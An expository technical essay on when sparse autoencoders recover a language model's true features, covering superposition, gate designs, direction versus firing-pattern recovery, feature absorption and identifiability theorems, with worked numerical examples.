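# Feature recovery by sparse autoencoders: when it is justified and when it fails

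## What a sparse autoencoder computes and why its latents are read as features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to decompose the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word). This vector typically has hundreds or thousands of entries. A single entry, the output of one neuron, seldom has a single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

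An SAE takes the whole vector as input and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A latent is the SAE unit that controls one of these directions. The inputs that activate a latent often have something obvious in common, such as being in Arabic script. Researchers then tend to call the latent a feature of the language model, meaning something that the model itself represents. Training the SAE does not check whether this claim about the model is true.

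### Activation vectors as sparse sums

The method rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

x = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Here x is the activation vector, with d entries. Each column aᵢ of the matrix A is the direction of one ground-truth feature, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature on the input. Strengths are never negative, and at most K of the M strengths are nonzero on any one input. Their example is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The features for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory would all have positive strengths, while the strengths of features for cats or algebraic geometry would be zero. The set of features active on one input is called an event. Most real text presumably produces joint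 events, in which several features are active together. In a singleton event, exactly one feature is active, and much of the theory of recovery depends on how often such events occur.

Researchers do not agree on what the hypothesis says. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates two versions. In one, each feature corresponds to a position along a single direction. In the other, the representation must be mathematically linear, so that doubling the vector doubles the strength of the same feature. A direction along which a network stores the cosine of an angle satisfies the first version but not the second, because doubling the value gives the cosine of a different angle or a number outside the range −1 to 1, which cannot be a cosine.

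The word "feature" also has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which shaped most of this work, considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any they have yet to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues used the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that it was slightly circular. In a synthetic experiment the difficulty disappears because the experimenter chooses A and z and can compare the SAE with them, but a real language model has no such ground truth.

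### More features than dimensions

M is probably much larger than d. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, and a network can use these if some overlap is acceptable. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it also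 appear weakly active.

Superposition also makes A impossible to invert, so many different sets of strengths give the same activation vector. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, placing red, green and blue in a plane at 120° to one another. Dark red (one third red, nothing else) then lands on the same point as salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). If at most two of the three colours may be present, every point in the plane corresponds to only one combination of strengths, but salmon and white can no longer be represented because they need all three.

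The same argument works in general. Suppose A never shrinks a vector with at most 2K non-zero entries below some fixed fraction γ > 0 of its length. Two different K-sparse sets of strengths differ by a vector with at most 2K non-zero entries. A cannot send that difference to zero, so the two sets produce different activation vectors. Peng and colleagues build this condition into their definition of a dictionary. The condition guarantees that z is recoverable when A is known, but the SAE also has to find A.

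### Encoder, gate and decoder

The SAE computes an estimate of the strengths and then rebuilds the input from it:

ẑ = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dẑ + c

The encoder has one row of W and one entry of b for each latent. It takes the dot product of the row with x, adds the bias, and so gives each latent a number known as its pre-activation. The function g contains the gate, the rule that decides whether a latent is on or off for the given vector. A latent whose entry in ẑ is above zero fires on that input. The columns of D are the decoder directions, which together form the SAE's dictionary, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to lower the average of

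‖x − x̂‖² + λS(ẑ)

over a large sample of activation vectors (8 billion in the case of Bricken and colleagues). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and λ sets how much error a sparser code is worth. S is commonly the L1 norm, the sum of the strengths, or L0, the number of latents that fire. With L1 there is a loophole, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, spell out: halve every strength and double every decoder direction, and the penalty halves although the reconstruction and the number of active latents stay the same. The usual remedy is to hold each decoder direction at length one.

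A linear read-out could not replace the gate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two independent on/off features, each on with probability p, are stored in a single number as their difference. The best linear read-out explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU read-out is wrong only when both features are on, and it explains about 95% of the variance at p = 0.05. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the general point that storing features linearly does not imply that a linear probe can read them.

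Most papers use ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK as the gate. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It is usually paired with an L1 penalty, which also shrinks all strengths. JumpReLU sets everything below a learned positive threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged, so a latent can stay at zero on faint false signals. A ReLU latent can do this only by lowering its bias, which makes it underestimate the true signals. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero, so the number of active latents is fixed in advance and the loss needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to language models.

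Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive all three gates from the iterative algorithm that classical sparse coding uses to find ẑ. An SAE encoder amounts to the first step of that algorithm, with free weights to make up for the missing steps. They also object that none of the gates allows a negative strength, so a two-sided concept such as male versus female has to occupy two latents.

### A pass through three latents

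Suppose the earlier colour directions, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), are now the directions of three ground-truth features. The SAE has the best possible dictionary, with decoder directions equal to these three. The rows of W are the same directions, both biases are zero, and the gate is a ReLU.

If feature 1 alone is active, at strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three rows are 2, −1 and −1. The gate sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder returns 2a₁ = (2, 0), which matches the input exactly. The first row of the table shows this singleton event, and the other rows show joint events.

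| True strengths z | Activation vector x | Pre-activations Wx | Latents ẑ | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| (2, 1.5, 0) | (1.25, 1.30) | (1.25, 0.5, −1.75) | (1.25, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0.43) | 0.81 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

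With strengths (2, 1, 0), interference from feature 1 exactly cancels the evidence for feature 2, so latent 2 stays off even though the dictionary is correct. With an L1 penalty at λ = 0.1, the code (1.5, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90, while the true strengths would have a loss of only 0.30. A sparse coder that searched over all codes would find the one with the lower loss, but this encoder does not. If feature 2 has strength 1.5 instead, latent 2 fires at a third of the correct strength. A JumpReLU gate with threshold 1, or a TopK gate with k = 1, would turn it off again.

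When all three features are active at strength 1, their directions sum to zero, so no latent fires and the reconstruction is perfect. The loss is as low as possible, even though the input violates the sparsity assumption and the SAE has missed every feature present. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder of any kind could detect them, because the input is identical to one with no active features.

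### The inference from latent to feature

The usual reasoning goes like this:

1. The SAE reconstructs activation vectors well, and only a few latents fire on each input.
2. The inputs on which a given latent fires most strongly share a meaning.
3. Therefore the latent is a feature that the network represents.

The idea goes back to early SAE work on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argued that, since superposition needs sparse features, a set of directions that rebuilds each activation vector from a sparse combination may well be the network's own. In the same year, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a layer of 512 neurons and examined some of them closely. Their best-known latent fires on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active.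 By 2024, Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

Reconstruction and sparsity alone are weak evidence that an SAE's latents are features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Each activation vector would have its own latent, so the latents would reveal nothing about how the vectors are composed.

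Shared meaning among the top inputs is better evidence, but it is easy to overrate. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" scores well because it covers all the strong activations, but it is far too broad. The top inputs also don't show which inputs activate a latent weakly, or which related inputs it misses. For the Arabic latent, 98% of tokens with activations above 5 were in Arabic script, compared with 25% where the latent was barely active. It also did not fire on the prefix "al-", the definite article, where a different latent fired.

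Bricken and colleagues worried that latents might reflect structure in the training text and have nothing to do with how the network works, so they did not rely on the top examples. They removed the latent's contribution and found that the network got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also found a closely matching latent (correlation 0.91) in a second network trained from a different random start. But they took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. I think that caution was right for the evidence they had.

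### Where the inference can break

Recovery can mean that a decoder direction points nearly the same way as a ground-truth direction, or that a latent fires on nearly the same inputs as the feature. The training loss measures neither. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and treat recovery as a separate outcome from reconstruction and sparsity. They advise testing a suspected cause of failure while holding other conditions constant. Getting from activation vectors to a claim about features takes five steps.

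Peng and colleagues observe that if two features are active on exactly the same inputs, no method can separate them using those inputs.

The objective is another possible source of error, because even a perfect minimiser of the loss may give a different description from the one the network uses. Dorrell (2026) notes in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that when an SAE behaves strangely, the cause may lie in the network or in the SAE itself. He therefore studies ideal solutions, without an encoder.

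The researcher chooses the number of latents and how many of them may fire, without knowing M or K for a real model. An SAE with fewer latents than there are features cannot give each feature its own latent.

The encoder can fail even when the dictionary is correct, as it did on the strengths (2, 1, 0). Bricken and colleagues accepted a weak encoder partly because they feared that a stronger sparse-coding algorithm would extract features that the network's own simple layers could not read.

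Last, training may not find the best dictionary. Some latents stop firing entirely, and two runs that differ only in random seed can learn different sets of latents.

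## Recovering a direction and recovering a firing pattern

The decoder sets a latent's direction, while the encoder and gate set its firing pattern. Training links the two only through the reconstruction, so a latent can match a ground-truth feature's direction but not its firing pattern, or the reverse.

Peng and colleagues define recovery separately for each. Fix a threshold η between 0 and 1. The SAE recovers the direction aᵢ of feature i if some latent j satisfies

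⟨âⱼ, aᵢ⟩ > η

where âⱼ is the latent's decoder direction. Both vectors have length one, so the left side is the cosine of the angle between them. The SAE recovers the activation of feature i if some latent j and some cut-off τ satisfy

F1(zᵢ > 0, ẑⱼ > τ) > η

F1 measures how well the latent works as a yes/no detector of the feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's inputs on which the latent fires, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Direction recovery is defined without the inputs and activation recovery without the decoder. Both definitions require only that some latent passes, so one latent can match the feature's direction while a different one matches its firing pattern.

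The cut-off τ lets a researcher ignore weak activations. This matters for latents like the Arabic one, which detects Arabic well when strongly active but poorly when barely active. With up to 131,072 latents to choose from, the best F1 can be high by luck, so Peng and colleagues pick the latent and the cut-off on one part of their labelled data and report F1 on another. F1 also depends on how common the feature is. A latent that fires on every input scores 0.67 if the feature is present on half of the inputs, but 0.02 if it is present on 1%.

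### A parent and a child

Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, with p representing, say, pets and c representing dogs. Suppose the child c is present in 40% of the cases where its parent p is present, and never without p. Each has strength 1 when present, so the activation vector is p in 60% of these cases and p + c in the other 40%.

Suppose an SAE has two latents. Latent 1 has direction p but fires only when c is absent. Latent 2 has direction (p + c)/√2 and fires exactly when c is present, with strength √2. The reconstruction is perfect on every input. An ordinary ReLU encoder with rows p − c and √2c and no biases produces these activations. The input p gives pre-activations of 1 and 0, and the input p + c gives 0 and √2.

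| Latent | Feature | Cosine | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p (parent) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | p (parent) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 1 | c (child) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | c (child) | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An SAE can recover a feature's direction without recovering its activation, or the reverse. With η = 0.8, the SAE recovers the parent's direction but not its activation, since no latent matches the parent's activation with an F1 above 0.75. It recovers the child's activation but not its direction, since no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the child's direction.

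SAEs do learn this solution, which needs one active latent per event, while the true description needs 1.4 on average. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained a four-latent SAE on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered the directions and firing patterns of all four. They then let one feature (the child, present on 5% of inputs) fire only alongside another (the parent, present on 25%). The parent's latent kept the right direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent learned the sum of the two directions. Since the child was present in a fifth of the parent's events, the parent's latent had a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

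The cosine does not measure how many of a feature's events a latent misses. If the child is present in a share q of the parent's events, latent 1 has an F1 of 2(1 − q)/(2 − q). F1 is 0.97 for q = 5% and 0.18 for q = 90%, but the cosine is 1 in both cases.

Something similar happens in SAEs trained on real models. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They wrote the decoder directions of the smaller SAEs as mixtures of the largest SAE's directions, which stood in for the unknown ground truth. The direction for the prefix "a" had a weight of 0.91 in a latent from the 512-latent SAE and 0.92 in a latent from the 2,048-latent SAE. These two latents are nearly the same in direction, but on inputs with the prefix "ab", the smaller SAE's latent had a recall of 96% and the larger SAE's had a recall of 24%.

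### Thresholds and averages

Whether latent 2 counts as recovering the child's direction depends on the threshold η. Peng and colleagues use 0.7 as their default when they match directions between SAEs, and latent 2's cosine of 0.71 just passes. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite recovery rates on synthetic data computed at 0.9, which latent 2 clearly fails to reach. The square of the cosine is the share of a latent's squared length that lies along the feature, so a threshold of 0.7 allows about half of it to lie in other directions, and 0.9 allows about a fifth. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. A match at 0.7 is therefore strong evidence that two directions are related, but much weaker evidence that they are the same.

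Averages can hide the problem too. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, computes each latent's F1 as a detector of its best-matching feature, then averages over the latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the accompanying direction score, which pairs decoder directions with true directions one to one and averages the absolute cosines. The parent-child SAE would score 0.88 for firing and 0.85 for direction. Both scores look good, although each feature has a direction or a firing pattern that the SAE failed to recover.

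The benchmark averages F1 over latents, so a feature that no latent detects does not lower the score. Peng and colleagues' definition instead starts from a feature and looks for a latent. The direction score is also lenient because it uses an absolute value. A decoder direction exactly opposite to the true one gets the maximum score, even though a latent with non-negative strength cannot represent that feature.

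### The right inputs with the wrong direction

In the table, the child's latent had a perfect firing pattern while the parent's did not. It is also possible for both latents to fire on exactly the right inputs while the child's direction is wrong. Peng and colleagues give an identity that holds for any number λ:

z_p p + z_c c = (z_p + λz_c) p + z_c (c − λp)

The right side is the same activation vector written with a different child direction, c − λp, and a different strength for the parent. Both strengths remain non-negative if λ ≥ 0. The parent's latent still fires exactly when p is present, and the child's latent fires exactly when c is present, so both have an F1 of 1. But the cosine between the child's latent and c is 1/√(1 + λ²), which is 0.71 for λ = 1 and 0.45 for λ = 2. Reconstruction error and L0 are the same for all these values of λ, so we can't use them to identify the true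 direction.

Peng and colleagues' definition limits how far a dictionary can drift, because the dictionary must not shrink sparse vectors below a fraction γ of their length. As λ grows, the child's latent turns towards −p and comes close to cancelling the parent's. With γ = 0.5, the cosine between the child's latent and c cannot fall below about 0.66 in this example.

The SAE in the table corresponds to λ = −1. The parent's strength becomes z_p − z_c, which is zero whenever both features have strength 1, so latent 1 does not fire. Peng and colleagues rule out negative λ by assuming that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent, because the parent's latent would then need a negative strength. Under this and other assumptions, they prove that a good enough dictionary recovers the activations of common parents and children. They do not claim that it recovers directions for such data, but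 they prove recovery of both directions and activations for data in which any two features sometimes occur apart.

### When the two notions coincide

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, claims that, in general, recovering a direction does not imply recovering a firing pattern, or vice versa, and that the two coincide only under specific structural conditions. Its two examples are a regime in which single-feature events dominate and a regular simplex, in which the angles between all directions are equal, like the three colours at 120°. The paper also traces several failures of recovery to the population objective, the training loss averaged over the whole data distribution, so more data or longer training would not fix these failures.

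The parent and child example shows why single-feature events help. If most pets in the data are not dogs, p usually occurs alone, and the F1 of latent 1 approaches 1. But c never occurs alone, so the cosine of latent 2 stays at 0.71 however rare dogs are. If c sometimes occurred without p, latent 2 could reconstruct only half of the squared length of those inputs, and a direction closer to c would reduce the loss.

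### A correct dictionary with incorrect codes

Even when features fire independently, an SAE can recover their directions without accurately recovering their firing pattern. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated a million vectors from 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 independently chosen features active at a time. After they matched latents to features, a ReLU SAE's decoder directions were almost perfect, with an average cosine of 0.983, but the correlation between its latents' strengths and the true strengths was only 0.833. When they kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder by solving a separate sparse-coding problem for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975.

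Most of the error in this case therefore came from the encoder. But correlation reflects strengths as well as on/off decisions, so some of the gain may come from better estimates of strength for latents that were already firing on the right inputs. Solving for each input helped very little when the dictionary was wrong. With 12,288 features, the decoder cosine was 0.367, and the correlation rose from 0.157 to 0.168.

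*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that even a correct dictionary with exact reconstruction does not guarantee correct strengths. For example, the three colour directions sum to zero, so adding 0.5 to all three strengths leaves the activation vector unchanged. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the code (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) reconstructs the input perfectly but has nonzero strengths for two absent features.

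The uniqueness argument for sparse codes still holds, so this kind of error can occur only if the input has too many active features, the SAE code has too many active latents, or the dictionary fails the condition on 2K-sparse vectors. Without ground truth, a researcher cannot easily check any of these on a language model.

The paper derives upper and lower bounds on the error. The upper bound depends on sparsity and on coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions in the dictionary. The lower bound attributes part of the error to unstable dynamics between the encoder and decoder. As a remedy, the paper proposes an extra training term that rewards self-consistent latents, and it reports that this improved recovery on synthetic and real data without changing the architecture.

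Two training runs can learn nearly the same dictionary but activate different latents on the same input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder that reaches a given reconstruction accuracy has an alternative that reaches the same accuracy with different latents active on some inputs. The paper also measures the effect on synthetic data, using SAEs that keep the k largest pre-activations in absolute value. Matched decoder directions from different runs had an average cosine of 0.935, but on a typical input, only 48.7% of the latents active in either run were active in both. Replacing the encoders with a greedy sparse-coding algorithm while keeping the dictionaries raised this overlap to 91.4%.

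The result was reversed on activation vectors from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The encoders had an overlap of 0.631 and the greedy algorithm only 0.398, although the average cosine between the dictionaries was 0.873. So a better solver doesn't always help, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that the learned dictionary leaves the codes ambiguous. If a latent fires on different inputs in two runs, at least one run has the wrong firing pattern. Matching patterns don't prove recovery, though, because both could be wrong in the same way.

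### Which uses need which kind of recovery

Steering, in which a researcher changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activation vectors, depends mainly on the decoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct:

x′ = x + D(ẑ′ − ẑ)

Raising one latent by an amount s adds s times its decoder direction, whether or not the latent usually fires on the right inputs. In the parent-child example, latent 1 is ideal for adding "pet", although it does not fire on 40% of pets. Latent 2 adds "pet" and "dog" in equal parts. This may be an advantage on a text without pets, because "dog" never occurs without "pet" in the data. On a text about cats, where "pet" is already present, latent 2 would add it again.

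Setting a feature's latent to zero suppresses the feature only on inputs where the latent fires. Latent 1 is already zero on every dog input, so zeroing it there leaves "pet" in place. Subtracting the component of x along p removes "pet" from every input and requires only the direction.

Detecting and counting a feature require recovering its firing pattern. Someone who counts pets with latent 1 finds 60% of them. Someone who studies which latents fire together would find that latents 1 and 2 never do, and might conclude that no pet is a dog, although every dog is a pet. Chanin and colleagues found a real case in an SAE for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but did not fire on the token "short". They warn that such gaps matter most when a latent is meant to catch every instance of bias or deception. A missed case there gives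 false reassurance, even if the decoder direction is correct.

A circuit claim is a claim that the model computes one feature from others, or uses it to produce an output. Supporting it requires recovering both the firing pattern, which determines the inputs on which the feature takes part, and the direction, which determines what the feature passes on to later layers. On "short", Chanin and colleagues found that a latent for the word itself had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. This latent's cosine with the direction for "starts with S" was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so added a similar amount of that direction. When they removed the component along this direction from the latent, its effect disappeared. A circuit diagram drawn from firing patterns alone would show the word "short" producing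 the letter S and leave out the general "starts with S" feature responsible for the effect.

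## When the data allow only one sparse description

An SAE with a perfect encoder, unlimited data and flawless training could still learn the wrong features, because the same activation vectors may have more than one sparse description. Recovery requires that each activation vector have only one sparse code in the true dictionary, A, and that the vectors together fit only one dictionary. The first condition is easier to analyze, so suppose for now that the researcher knows A.

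### Unique codes in a known dictionary

Two codes z and z′ give the same activation vector when A(z − z′) = 0, which means the columns of A, weighted by the entries of z − z′, sum to zero. The spark of A is the smallest number of columns that can sum to zero with nonzero weights. Two codes with at most k nonzero entries each differ in at most 2k entries, so if the spark is above 2k, no two different codes this sparse give the same activation vector.

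This condition is sufficient, but stricter than necessary when strengths cannot be negative. The three colour directions at 120° have a spark of 3, because all three sum to zero and no two of them cancel. The condition therefore guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active colour. Codes with two active colours are also unique, but only because strengths cannot be negative.

Finding the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, since it means checking an enormous number of column sets. Coherence, written μ, needs only the cosines between pairs of columns, and it gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose s columns cancel with weights c₁ to c_s, and c₁ is the largest in absolute value. Taking the dot product of the sum with a₁ gives

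c₁ = −(c₂⟨a₂, a₁⟩ + … + c_s⟨a_s, a₁⟩)

None of the s − 1 terms on the right is larger in size than μ|c₁|, so (s − 1)μ must be at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and it exceeds 2k whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

If a code with k active entries satisfies this condition from David Donoho and Michael Elad, it is the unique sparsest code for its activation vector.

### Five rays in a plane

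Five unit vectors r₁ to r₅, spaced 72° apart in a plane, form the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' small network learned when its five features were rarely active. The cosine is 0.309 between neighbouring rays and −0.809 between rays two steps apart. The coherence is therefore 0.809 and the limit on k is 1.12, so the condition covers only codes with one active ray.

Rays 1 and 3 are 144° apart, and their sum points halfway between them, along ray 2:

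r₁ + r₃ = 0.618 r₂

A joint event in which features 1 and 3 both have strength 1 gives exactly the same activation vector as a singleton event in which feature 2 has strength 0.618. A perfect sparse coder chooses the singleton because it is sparser. If the joint event occurred, the coder therefore reports a feature that is absent and misses both features that are present. Any gate that avoids this mistake will misread weak singletons as joint events. Donoho and Elad's condition still holds, because the singleton is the unique sparsest code, but the condition guarantees that the sparsest code is the true one only if the true code is sparse enough to satisfy it.

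Unequal strengths don't remove the ambiguity. If feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 3 has strength 1, the vector has three codes with two active rays each:

| Strengths of the five rays | Active rays | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 and 3 | 3.00 |
| (1, 0.62, 0, 0, 0) | 1 and 2 | 1.62 |
| (0, 2.24, 0, 0, 1.62) | 2 and 5 | 3.85 |

Every vector in the plane that does not lie along a ray has three such codes, one with neighbouring rays and two with rays two steps apart. All three have the same L0, but the code with neighbouring rays always has the lowest L1 penalty. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours, so if all pairs are equally common, the code with the lowest L1 penalty is wrong for half of all two-feature events.

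### How much coherence guarantees

Real activation vectors have far more than two dimensions, so their features can overlap much less, but the guarantee is still weak. A coherence of 0.15 gives a limit of 3.8, which means at most 3 active features. For 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the coherence is typically about 0.19, so the guarantee also covers at most 3. Even the best possible arrangement of that many directions in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.033, so the guarantee would cover at most 15 active features, while SAEs of this size often have 40 active latents.

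The bound is so weak because it assumes that every pair of active features overlaps as much as the worst pair in the dictionary, and that none of the interference cancels. Random directions in 768 dimensions mostly overlap far less than that, and half of their cosines are negative, so some of the interference cancels. The interference from 39 other features of equal strength is then about 0.2 times the strength of one feature, while the worst case allows more than 7 times.

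The spark bound allows far more active features. Any 768 of the random directions are linearly independent with probability one, so the spark is 769 and codes with up to 384 active features are unique. But this holds only if the activation vector is known exactly, and an SAE never reconstructs its input exactly. If a combination of directions almost cancels, two very different codes can produce almost the same vector.

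The restricted isometry property (RIP) deals with this. In the form that Nelson and colleagues use, a dictionary D has the property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. Apply this to the difference between two codes, which has up to 2k active entries. If both codes reconstruct the same input with an error of at most ε, the distance between them is at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). A small error in the vector can then cause only a small error in the strengths. The condition that Peng and colleagues build into their definition of a dictionary is the left half of this inequality.

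For a typical set of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, δ is about 0.75, and the distance between the codes is at most 4ε. But the RIP must hold for every set. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents out of 4,096, so nobody can check them all.

### Unique dictionaries

Even when codes in the true dictionary are unique, a different dictionary may fit the data equally well. Earlier mathematical work, including a 2015 paper by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer, established when the dictionary is also unique. Peng and colleagues summarise these results as showing that no other dictionary with exactly M directions and at most K active features fits the same data if the strengths are varied enough.

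That leaves a gap for SAEs, because M and K are unknown. A rival dictionary might have fewer directions, or use fewer of them at a time. Peng and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers such rivals. Let the rival have m directions, at most k of which are active on any input, and suppose that it reproduces every activation vector exactly. It must also satisfy the same condition against shrinking sparse vectors. If the data are rich enough, the rival is identical to the true dictionary, apart from the order of the directions, in each of these cases:

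- m = M and k = K
- k < K, whatever the size of m
- m < M and k < 2K

The last two cases are impossible because the true dictionary has neither k < K nor m < M. No exact description uses fewer than K features on every input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K features on some input, twice the original description length.

The doubling is easiest to see when K = 1. Suppose the five rays occur only one at a time. A latent that fires alone covers one ray, so an SAE that allows one active latent needs five latents. Three latents at 120° could reproduce all five rays, but two of them would have to fire for most rays. The proof for larger K links each true direction to the rival directions needed to rebuild it, then shows that if k < 2K, each true direction can be paired with a different rival direction. The rival dictionary therefore cannot have fewer directions than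 the true one.

Choosing features is like choosing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree in a field, they would then have to combine it with another new word, "nosidewalk". Their vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the description would take two words instead of one.

"Rich enough" is a strong requirement. For every set of K features, some inputs must activate only features in that set, and the features' strengths on those inputs must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. If K = 2, for example, the strengths of each pair of features must not all lie on a finite number of lines.

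Theorem 1 does not rule out a different dictionary that has more than M directions and uses K or more of them at a time, so exact reconstruction does not guarantee that a wide SAE has recovered the true one. It also does not cover approximate descriptions, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate "recovery principle" for SAEs that are too small and imperfect.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusion this strong could count as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis and the richness condition both held, all exact SAEs of the right size and sparsity would have to agree. Real SAEs often disagree, although they are never exact.

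### Agreement between two SAEs

Nelson and colleagues ask that SAEs agree with each other rather than with the ground truth, because agreement between SAEs can be measured on real models. They call an SAE design nearly identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same dictionary and codes, once the researcher has matched the latents and their signs.

Their Theorem 3.2 proves, as mentioned earlier, that different sets of latents from one dictionary can reconstruct an input equally accurately. In their dictionary, the first k columns are perpendicular. Two more columns lie in the plane of the last two perpendicular ones, and all remaining columns lie in the span of the first k. Any reconstruction can then use the first k columns, or replace the last two of them with the two extra ones. Both versions use at most k latents and have the same error, so an encoder could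 produce either.

The five rays are a small example of the same ambiguity. But this construction puts the entire dictionary in k dimensions, so any k + 1 of its columns can cancel, and Peng and colleagues' definition would exclude it. The theorem proves only that some dictionaries leave the codes undetermined. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, based on the experiments, that different training runs are *likely* to give different results.

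The positive result, Theorem 3.6, concerns two SAEs with the same number of latents and the same k. Both must satisfy these conditions:

- **Isometry.** Take any two sets of latents that fire together on real inputs. The RIP inequality holds, with δ below 1, for all codes that use only latents from these two sets.
- **Richness.** For every latent, there are two inputs on which it fires and no other latent fires on both.
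- **Diversity.** Whenever a set of k latents fires together, its strengths vary across a region of k-dimensional space, with no gaps of zero probability inside the region.
- **Small residual.** The reconstruction error stays below a fixed limit on every input. The limit depends on δ, k and the diversity of the strengths.

Nelson and colleagues call the isometry condition "approximate RIP". It ignores combinations of latents that never occur, so it is much weaker than the full RIP, but the guarantee covers only the data distribution on which the SAEs were trained. Researchers can estimate the condition from samples.

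The proof works by intersecting subspaces. Suppose some headlines activate latents for tennis and England, and others activate latents for tennis and France. The vectors in each group fill part of a plane, and a second SAE with a small error must use nearly the same two planes. The planes meet in a single line, the direction for tennis, so the second SAE must have a latent close to that line. When the two SAEs' directions nearly agree, their codes do too, and the differences in both shrink to zero as the error does.

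After their paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that their original diversity assumption was too weak. The proof needs a varied batch of inputs on which the second SAE also keeps one fixed set of latents active. The version above guarantees such a batch, which the original did not. The Lean proof now covers the final bounds but not the step from the new assumption to the batch.

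If one of the two "SAEs" were the network's own dictionary, the same argument would show that the other recovers the true features. But the argument would require the trained SAE to have exactly as many latents as the network has features, with the same number active. Nelson and colleagues make no such claim for real models.

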